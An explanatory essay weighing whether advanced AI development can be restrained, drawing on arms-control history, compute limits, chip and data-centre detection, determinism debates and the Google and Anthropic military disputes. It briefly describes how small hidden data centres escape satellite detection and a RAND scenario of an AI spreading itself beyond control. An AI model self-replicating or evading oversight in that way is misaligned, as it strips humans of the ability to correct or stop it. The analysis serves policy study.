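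Many of the nuclear agreements have also ended. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed inspections to verify this. Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, had already described the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces and observation flights as abandoned. For the first time since the early 1970s, no agreement limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. They are still far smaller than in the 1980s, when the world had about 70,000 warheads.

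The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet germ programme and Syria's hidden bombs partly support this argument, but the agreements those governments broke still restrained almost every other country.

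New talks would probably have to include China, whose arsenal is growing but is still much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks it is harder to combine inspection with security when forces are small. A rival whose inspectors learn where a country keeps a few dozen missiles may be able to destroy most of them. Vaynman is more hopeful. In her 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that a change of leadership or social unrest in a rival state can create enough uncertainty to make an agreement possible. The 1987 missile treaty came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, when Soviet leaders decided that their generals had resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

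## When does restraint hold, and how does AI compare?

Nobody knows how often people have held back from a useful technology, because nobody has a complete list of the technologies they could have built. AI Impacts has investigated three cases closely and lists eleven more, from airships to fracking, that it considers plausible but has not studied. In a comment about his own project, Maas counted about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed proper investigation.

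### Counting technologies that nobody built

Even a long survey probably undercounts restraint because people forget designs that nobody built, a bias Maas describes in his Verfassungsblog essay. Edward Teller, for example, had plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, so few people have heard of it. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, thinks that with technology in general, people see only the results of old decisions and assume there was no alternative.

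Many of the unbuilt technologies may have been bad ideas. In 1963 the United States put several hundred million copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then dropped the project. Astronomers had protested, but communications satellites were also doing the job better. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. Heavy batteries and short range seem a more likely explanation. Engineers might have improved the batteries sooner if more people had wanted quiet, clean cars, but that is hard to test. Maas accepts that the reasons for restraint are often hard to separate, and his ratings of each case's strength are subjective.

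Valuable technologies also go undeveloped when nobody objects to them. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She takes this as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people think. It also means that a ten-year delay after an ethical objection doesn't prove that the objection caused the delay.

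A hypothetical tally shows how much these corrections matter. Suppose a historian starts with 40 technologies known to have faced opposition, of which 30 went ahead and 10 did not. The historian then finds 20 forgotten technologies that were also never built, bringing the unbuilt total to 30. The historian decides that 18 of those would never have worked and that cost or self-interest would have stopped another six anyway.

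| Invented tally | Held back | Went ahead | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered cases | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Add 20 forgotten cases | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Remove 18 that would not have worked | 12 | 30 | 29% |
| Remove 6 that would have stopped anyway | 6 | 30 | 17% |

If the historian had judged only 5 of the unbuilt technologies unworkable, the third row would show 45%, so the result depends heavily on guesses about whether untested machines would have worked. Maas's collection is good evidence against the claim that people always build what they can. He also says, plausibly, that the record is better than people at the time often expected. But the collection is no basis for estimating the odds for AI. Comparing the cases where restraint held with those where it failed is more useful, because it shows why the outcomes differed.

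### Conditions that recur

Restraint is easiest when people give up little. Couples who can test their embryos have less need to edit them, and Nixon could do without germ weapons because he had nuclear ones. Restraint is also easier when a technology's benefits come slowly or go mostly to others, as they would for a country that cooled the planet at its own expense.

Someone also has to be able to police the limit. As in arms control, this is easier when the limit is clear, few actors could cross it, and outsiders can see what those actors are doing.

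Objectors generally do better before an industry exists. A young field is small, and AI Impacts observes that policymakers and the public tend to defer to what they take to be its official view, so a few prestigious scientists can stop or restart work on a subject. Later, it may take an accident or scandal to change people's minds. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts isn't sure whether these warning shots, harmful but survivable incidents that change how people judge a technology, cause the opposition or just give opponents a good example. It is also hard to control what the public concludes from them. Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public decided there should be no reactors at all.

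Restraint lasts longer if the people who grant permission gain nothing by granting it, as with the ethics boards that review medical trials. The norm behind the rule may matter more than the legal penalty. AI Impacts thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in violation of medical ethics, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived.

These conditions come from the same cases they have to explain, and eight conditions are a lot for so few cases. The hydrogen bomb is a useful check on them. In 1949 very few countries could hope to build one, outsiders would probably have detected a test, little work had begun, and a pledge not to test would have drawn a clear line. The United States also had atomic bombs as a substitute. Its leaders still went ahead with the hydrogen bomb because they feared the Soviet Union would build one. The conditions make restraint easier,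 but a frightened government can go ahead even when most of them hold.

### AI against the same conditions

Researchers have measured or estimated several of these conditions for AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks who owns the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre would have to be to escape notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty, which had to set a threshold.

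| Condition | Where it helped before | AI in late 2026 | Does it favour restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Testing embryos instead of editing them | Existing and specialised AI could supply many of the benefits | Partly |
| Slow or uncapturable benefits | Solar geoengineering | Developers already earn fast-growing revenue | No |
| Few capable actors | Mirror bacteria | Five companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count | Yes, for now |
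| Visible activity | Battleships | Large data centres are easy to see, but their work is not | Partly |
| Early stage | Geoengineering research | A large industry exists, but nobody has built superintelligence | Mostly no |
| Clear line | Blinding lasers | Treaty drafters can set an exact limit on training, but it will become outdated | Partly |
| Warning shots | Nuclear power after Chernobyl | Many incidents, but none on Chernobyl's scale | Not yet |
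| Regulators who don't profit from approval | Challenge trials | No US agency has to approve a model before its developer trains or releases it | No |

Maas was pessimistic about AI partly because of how companies pay for it. Projects have been easier to abandon when the payoff was distant and uncertain and there was nothing to sell along the way. AI companies sell each model while they develop the next. Past projects also often had a single owner, so one decision could end them, as when a Soviet committee stopped OGAS, a plan for a national computer network. AI has no single owner, and if one company gives up, its customers and researchers can move to competitors.

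The money involved has also grown. Around 2023, AI Impacts noted that people had forgone hundreds of billions of dollars or more in its three cases, while annual funding for AI was about $100 billion. Epoch AI now says that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The two measures differ, but the old comparison no longer offers much reassurance that AI could be restrained too. AI Impacts also expected developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, and so far they have.

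Substitutes might reduce the temptation to build AGI. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes building many forms of AI that remain human tools while keeping uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence off limits. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would likewise let people keep using existing systems. Such tools might be a good substitute for a hospital, but they would not be for a general who expects a rival to have a superintelligence.

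The chip industry is much more favourable to restraint. Heninger, who is more optimistic than Maas, stresses that at several stages of production only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with an index that American competition authorities use. It adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares of a market:

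$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

On an index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, scores 8,100, because Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of it. The memory itself comes from three firms and scores 4,174. The use of AI models scores only about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine equal providers. A government would therefore have a much better chance of controlling the supply of new chips than of controlling everyone who offers a model. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, as a last resort, governments could halt the production of new AI chips, because so few factories make them or their parts.

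Chips that are already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centres by the equivalent number of H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions of the rest have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

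An inspector also learns less from seeing a data centre than from seeing a reactor. A nuclear power plant under construction is soon obvious, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply both armies and the civilian economy rely on the technology. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons and may stand in a factory whose trade secrets an inspection could expose. According to War on the Rocks, AI computing "sits uneasily between the cases". Inspectors can count the chips in a large cluster, but companies use the same kinds of chips for ordinary business.

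### A line that moves

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would forbid any new training run of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above $10^{22}$. No one could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the permitted computation. Other proposals set the threshold as high as $10^{27}$ operations, a thousand times higher, because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

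Any such limit also becomes outdated as researchers find more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that a dangerous model would take $10^{26}$ operations to train today, 100 times the limit. With a factor of 3, it would slip under the limit in about four years:

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2$$

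With a factor of 60, this would take little more than a year. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to watch more and smaller sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten found hardest to detect. If an ordinary gaming computer were ever enough, a limit on computation would be useless. Barnett therefore thinks that a halt of more than a few months would also need restrictions on research into better methods. Research would be harder to check than chips, though he notes that relatively few people can advance the state of the art, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret.

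This is a reason to act early, but early restraint also postpones a technology's benefits. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by using it, which can do irreversible harm, and by waiting. Restraint now keeps open the option of halting later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. Even so, the paper judges that the public call in 2023 to pause giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and people have learned a lot from them.

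Barnett would answer that nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. He lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Safe experience with weaker systems is useful evidence about those systems and very similar ones, but less useful for judging a system that could do AI research by itself. By the time there was evidence about that system, halting might no longer be possible.

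### Could ordinary regulation stall AI?

Matthew Barnett, who regards advanced AI as inevitable, is among those who argue that an indefinite pause on AI would fail without a worldwide police state. Heninger disagrees, and uses nuclear power as a comparison. Someone told in 1978 that no American reactor begun after that year would run until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war or an economic collapse. In fact, regulators and opponents made reactors too expensive, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

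In Heninger's view, a field that regulators crush in one place usually doesn't move elsewhere. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, which need capital, skilled people, the rule of law and a prospect of profit. Countries that flout international norms seldom offer all of these. Russia and China relaxed some rules during the pandemic and approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so he thinks preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread.

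A stalled field can also lose its skills. In *Technically Lost*, a later essay, Maas describes how engineers in 2013 had to redesign almost the whole F-1 engine, which had powered the American moon rocket. The blueprints had survived, but too much had depended on custom parts and unwritten knowledge. He thinks such knowledge can fade in little more than a decade once production stops. Chipmaking might well lose knowledge this way, but a finished AI model wouldn't be lost, because it is a file that anyone can copy. The largest public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk.

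Heninger's nuclear example gives weaker support for a worldwide halt, because France and South Korea went on building reactors while American construction stalled. Rules apply locally, and AI development has at least two strong centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They think the two countries together could bring nearly everyone else into an agreement or hold them back, but they admit that the political will for one doesn't exist yet.

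Whether ordinary regulation would be enough depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. As long as it needs thousands of chips in a large building, inspectors could treat AI companies much as they treat nuclear plants. The draft treaty is already more intrusive than that, relying on intelligence agencies to find hidden chips and on interviews and whistleblowers to check for forbidden research. As training came to need fewer chips, enforcement would look more like the police state that Heninger hopes to avoid. He expects progress in methods to slow dramatically once money and talent leave the field. That seems right for human researchers, but AI systems that could do the research themselves would need only the chips.

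Most of Heninger's cases are pauses that have lasted about fifty years, and he admits that history offers much less evidence about a pause of a thousand years. He thinks such a long pause would require each generation to persuade the next that the restriction was worth keeping, which would be no easier for a police state than for an ordinary regulator.

### When partial success is not enough

Most of the restraint in the historical cases was partial but still worth having. AI Impacts points out that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with how much people built. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, so closing half of a country's plants removes roughly half of that worry. But if a single AI system could cause a global loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer correct or stop it, restraint as effective as the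 restraint on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

The norm against editing embryos shows the difference. It has worked well by any ordinary standard, since only one scientist is known to have broken it. But if that one violation had been enough to cause a catastrophe, the norm would have failed completely.

A violation of limits on AI may also be impossible to undo. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but that running it takes only a few. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. He also mentions a report from RAND, an American research institute, on how governments might stop an AI that was already spreading by itself. The options included shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but even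 these might not work.

This stricter standard applies only if one system could do that much damage, which is disputed. Other harms from AI, such as fraud and unemployment, probably grow with the number of people who use it. Partial restraint would reduce those harms, as it reduced the risks from reactors.

### How long might a ban last?

Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding the stricter standard is. Suppose that $n$ actors are capable of breaking a ban, that each has the same chance $p$ of doing so in any year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that nobody has broken it after $T$ years is

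$$(1-p)^{nT}$$

If each of ten actors has an independent 2% chance of breaking a ban in any given year, the chance that the ban holds for 20 years is $0.98^{200}$, or about 2%. With three actors at 1%, it is $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a ban can be very likely to fail even when each party is very likely to comply in any given year. For a ban on ten actors to have the same 55% chance of holding, each one's yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.3%.

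Reducing the number of capable actors is therefore about as valuable as making each of them more trustworthy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues for concentrating chips in few countries, so that fewer governments would have to agree. Inspection would also help. If inspectors caught and stopped three-quarters of all attempts in the ten-actor example, each actor's yearly risk would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and the ban's chance of lasting 20 years would rise from 2% to 37%.

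The assumption of independence probably makes the ban look more fragile than it would be. A war might lead several actors to break it in the same year, and if violations cluster like this, more years pass without any, given the same individual risks. The formula also keeps the number of actors fixed, which makes the ban look more durable than it would be. If cheaper training increased that number from three to ten after the first decade, with each actor's annual risk still at 1%, the chance of the ban lasting 20 years would fall from 55% to 27%.

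A ban that will probably fail within 20 years could still be useful. On these assumptions, a ban would last about five years on average if ten actors each had a 2% chance of breaking it each year, and more than thirty years if three actors each had a 1% chance. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. Five years would be enough only if that work went much faster than they expect.

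## Does economic and strategic pressure make advanced AI inevitable?

Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and incentives, more than human choices, fix which technologies appear and when. If it is true of AI, even a well-made ban only postpones the result. Barnett and colleagues make the boldest recent case for it. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which people can obstruct for a while but can't keep from the valley floor. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

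1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so nobody can freely choose the order. The telescope had to wait until people could grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do so independently.
3. If a technology gives its adopters quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, efforts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that could replace human workers in every job would give such advantages, and a country without it would fall far behind.
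5. Therefore people will build it, and the only choice left is whether to hasten it or wait for others.

The three men founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The most detailed reply, *Technocalvinism*, is by Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI to assist individual people rather than replace them. Both companies need talented engineers, and each would find hiring easier if the essay from its side persuaded more people.

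### How often do people invent the same thing?

Barnett and colleagues give examples of independent invention. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time.

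Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, studied about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970 to estimate how often more than one person pursues the same invention, which a list of examples can't show. He looked for other people who had tried to make each invention or had described a workable version, and found some in 105 cases (55%). In 72 cases (38%), at least two efforts succeeded or came close. Those rates are high, but well short of "almost all". They may still understate how replaceable the inventors were, because people tend to stop working on a problem once they hear somebody has solved it.

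For ordinary research the rates are far lower. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several studies and arrives at about 2–3% for a typical academic paper. If $q$ is the chance in any year that somebody else will publish an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody has done so after $T$ years is

$$(1-q)^T$$

If an idea has a 2–3% chance of being published each year, it has a 54–67% chance of remaining unpublished after 20 years. If an important idea attracts enough researchers to raise the annual chance to 10%, its chance of remaining unpublished falls to 12%. The Cold War provides a rough check because it kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

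Clancy concludes that the broad course of human knowledge would have been much the same had history gone differently, but that the details would not. This supports Barnett and colleagues on their most important point. People can see in advance that a machine able to do any job would be valuable, so if every current AI company closed, others would probably try again.

It is less clear how soon they would succeed. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4, a leading language model of its day, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But OpenAI was already trying to build such models and had the money. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but nobody built most of it until 1991, even though Sandberg notes that workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough.

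Barnett and colleagues also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who both had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies after more than 10,000 years without contact. Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which Mesoamerican peoples put on toys but never used for carts, even though the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago points out that people can push a cart themselves.

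A determinist could say that such societies weren't technologically advanced enough to count. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, warns that this makes the argument circular, because anyone who defines a civilisation by the technologies it developed will find that all civilisations developed them. But he accepts that recent societies resembling our own are probably a better guide. The countries now building AI draw on the same research, trade with one another and face similar military pressures, so the Aztecs are weak evidence for either side.

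### Which of the bans tested an ethical objection?

The third premise, that efforts to block a decisive technology fail, is based on a handful of historical cases. Few of them involved people who thought the technology was morally wrong.

| Case | Main reason for the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Printing, 15th and 16th centuries | Catholic monarchs wanted to suppress heresy | Protestantism spread despite licensing and censorship |
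| Industrial machinery, early 19th century | Britain wanted to keep its lead | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | The US government feared criminals and foreign enemies | Software spread over the internet, and the controls collapsed |
| Nuclear weapons | Fear of war, mass killing and stronger rivals | Nine states have them, and most that considered them do not |
| Nuclear power | Fear of accidents and waste | American construction nearly stopped |
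| Human cloning | Danger to the child and moral revulsion | No verified human clone |

Britain kept using its machines, and the US government kept using strong encryption. Both wanted to deny other people an advantage, which is nearly the opposite of restraint. Many of those who defied the encryption controls thought they were acting ethically because they were defending privacy.

Printing comes closer to an ethical test, because a king who believed that heretical books sent his subjects to hell was worried about harm to others as well as about his throne. But monarchs licensed printers instead of giving up printing, and Protestantism made little headway in Spain and Italy, where censorship was strict. Its spread elsewhere shows that monarchs couldn't control every use of the press, but not what would have happened if they had wanted no presses at all.

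Ethical objections mattered much more for nuclear weapons, nuclear power and cloning, and all three have seen at least some restraint. Barnett and colleagues respond that countries could do without nuclear power because coal, gas and dams produce electricity at a similar price. They discount cloning partly because only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Both answers are reasonable, but they leave nuclear weapons as almost the only case in which people raised ethical objections to a technology with a quick and decisive advantage.

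Drago complains that the argument for inevitability has become unfalsifiable. Determinists first claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once conditions are right, then narrow the claim to technologies with decisive advantages. If people give one up, determinists can always say that its advantages weren't decisive. The best repair is to ask what decision-makers believed beforehand. Tested that way, the claim holds up fairly well for weapons, since no great power is known to have given up, on moral grounds alone, a weapon it thought decisive. But there are very few cases to test it on, and most countries still don't have the bomb.

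The encryption case may still be a useful warning about AI, because a finished model is as easy to copy as an encryption program was. Governments have a much better chance of controlling how models are trained than how they spread afterward.

### Two older versions of the argument

Bostrom's 2009 technology completion conjecture is more cautious than the Mechanize essay, because it covers only what people will eventually obtain, not when. Sandberg explains that many people and institutions make decisions about technology, and a large enough group will always contain a few who want what the others have rejected. The conjecture therefore doesn't require technology to have a momentum of its own.

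Sandberg worries that some undiscovered capabilities could end civilisation, and he thinks this is a good reason to try to make the conjecture false through coordinated action. He also thinks bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers usually work openly and companies avoid legal risk. That matters for AI as long as only large companies can afford to build the most capable models.

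Bostrom has never treated a technology's eventual arrival as a reason to stop trying to influence its development. He introduced the idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Sandberg uses vaccines to show that the order in which technologies arrive can matter greatly, even if all of them are inevitable. There was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after ocean travel, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

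In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism, that could make some technologies hard to avoid. Societies that adopt a powerful tool become richer or stronger, and the rest then have to copy them, submit to them or depend on their protection. Eventually nearly every surviving society has the tool, including many that never wanted it. If Japan really did do without guns, it could do so only until stronger navies arrived, as American warships did in 1853.

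Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics may both be right, at different scales. A historian studying one invention closely will find arguments, accidents and choices, while someone comparing whole societies over centuries will mostly see the results of competition.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They find that the structure of the international system affects how hard leaders push for adoption. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also means the pressure varies. If governments can reduce the danger they pose to one another, they have less reason to hurry. The research also concerns the spread of technologies already invented, mostly abroad. A country that refuses to adopt an existing technology may fall behind its neighbours at once, but that immediate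 disadvantage does not arise with a technology nobody has built yet.

### Eventually, soon, or in this form

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that somebody will build it eventually, that somebody will build it soon, or that it will take the form companies are now pursuing. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

It is quite plausible that advanced AI will be built eventually. Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* argues that public policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will probably appear in some form. Inventors can survey the possibilities much better than biological evolution can, and they can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Most people who want to halt AI development could accept this, since a long delay may be all they want.

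Whether advanced AI arrives soon depends much more on what particular people decide. Drago lists choices that hastened the current boom. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by wealthy donors who expected no return. It then released ChatGPT, which most people inside the company didn't expect to succeed, and investors rushed in.

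Drago says that these decisions brought general intelligence decades closer. That is hard to establish, because computing was getting cheaper anyway and other laboratories were also working on language models. Without the decisions, the boom might have come only a few years later. Even that delay would show that the date was not fixed. Drago's other example, the American moon programme, shows that a government can also abandon a technology. The United States reached the Moon long before there was any commercial reason to go, and nobody has walked on it since 1972.

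Mechanize most needs the claim about form, because its business is replacing workers rather than assisting them. Barnett and colleagues argue that a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that full automation will outcompete any tool that needs a human user.

Drago thinks there could be competitive alternatives to artificial general intelligence, including narrow systems that are superhuman at one kind of problem and personal AIs that use what their owners know. He points out that governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and mass production then made it cheap. Tools that assist people might develop the same way, since anyone afraid of losing a job to a machine would want such tools.

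Part of this reply is out of date, because Drago relied on the clumsiness of the AI agents of 2025, and agents have since become much better at working alone. Renewable energy also had decades to catch up, while Drago fears that the market for assistive AI will shrink once many of its customers have lost their incomes. He admits that he can't guarantee success. Still, the robot example shows only that automation is attractive where nobody minds the absence of a person. Governments could require a human decision in medicine, policing or war, even if a machine were cheaper, and a company under such a rule would have a good reason to build different products.

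### The pressure in late 2026

Technology companies are investing heavily in AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026. In late October, Bloomberg put future commitments by these four companies and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, including leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Capital spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

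These commitments make restraint more expensive, because the companies have promised to pay for buildings and power whether or not the revenue arrives. As with the bomb project in 1945, the people in charge would have to justify the spending if they stopped. But not all of the revenue depends on building more capable systems, because the same data centres can run existing models for paying customers. A limit on training would reduce what investors hope to earn, but the data centres would still be worth something.

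High spending also doesn't prove that the spending will continue. Investors can lose confidence, as they did in the AI winters, and borrowing on this scale gives lenders some influence over what happens next. OpenAI and Anthropic each postponed some training in 2026 despite competing with each other.

American officials usually cite China as the strategic reason for hurrying. President Trump said in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails" on AI so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about any country that declines to adopt AI. China is trying to compete, but it has much less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. That comparison covers only two sites, and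 Chinese companies have done well with fewer chips. Still, it suggests that the United States could delay somewhat without falling far behind, and that its aim is better described as keeping its lead than as catching up.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Two disputes over military use have tested whether an AI company can keep an ethical limit under this pressure. One began at Google in 2018, when several thousand employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles in which it promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

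The protest changed what Google did, since managers had hoped for more military work, but it had much less effect on what the Pentagon got. Other contractors continued Maven, and the data company Palantir became the most important of them.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Its executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should be ahead. By then OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies, so Google was giving up business that its rivals were taking. In December 2025 the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform for its staff.

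Google replaced the specific promise with general commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) points out that Google doesn't say who defines responsibility, so presumably its own management will. The pledge lasted almost seven years. Google could withdraw it easily because it was only a company policy, and the employees who had won it had no formal power to keep it.

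### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has so far kept its limits on military use of its model, Claude, despite serious consequences. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared it a risk to the military supply chain.

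Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. One case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerns a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. In March a judge in San Francisco stopped the government from enforcing its wider ban on Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that in April the Washington court refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation while it considered the case, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic could at that point work with other agencies but not with the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

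At a hearing in May, two of the three judges in Washington seemed to doubt that they could overrule Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 28 August, Anthropic won another ruling against the blacklist, and Axios expected the government to appeal. The Washington case was still undecided. OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) noted that the Pentagon still listed the company as a risk in early September.

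This is better evidence of an ethical constraint than Google's pledge, because Anthropic kept to its position after the government began punishing it. The objection to surveillance was clearly about harm to other people. The objection to autonomous weapons was partly technical, since the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models weren't reliable enough and offered to help improve them. Anthropic also stood to gain from refusing, because some customers and researchers admired the refusal.

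The Pentagon still secured a supplier of advanced AI after Anthropic's refusal. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that its wording would prevent uses the government considered lawful. Anthropic's stand may therefore have influenced the terms OpenAI felt obliged to offer, although outsiders cannot easily check how the military uses the models.

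Google and Anthropic both continued to build more capable AI, and neither dispute was about whether they should. A company can refuse one customer and sell to others, but if it stopped developing better models, it would risk losing nearly all its customers. The two cases are therefore better evidence about limits on how AI is used than about restraint on AGI, which a company would find much harder to sustain alone.

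### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Geoffrey Hinton's "normal excuse", that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, is a personal version of determinism. It is true when someone else is able and willing to do the same work soon, and refusing would not influence them. The Pentagon's quick agreement with OpenAI shows that a leading AI company may be easy to replace as a supplier. A similar argument applies to a whole country, though less strongly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt.

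In other cases the excuse would have been false. He Jiankui could have told himself that somebody else would soon edit a baby's genes, but nobody is known to have done so since the third child was born in 2019. The comparison isn't perfect, because his prison sentence may have discouraged others, but few scientists were about to do the same thing.

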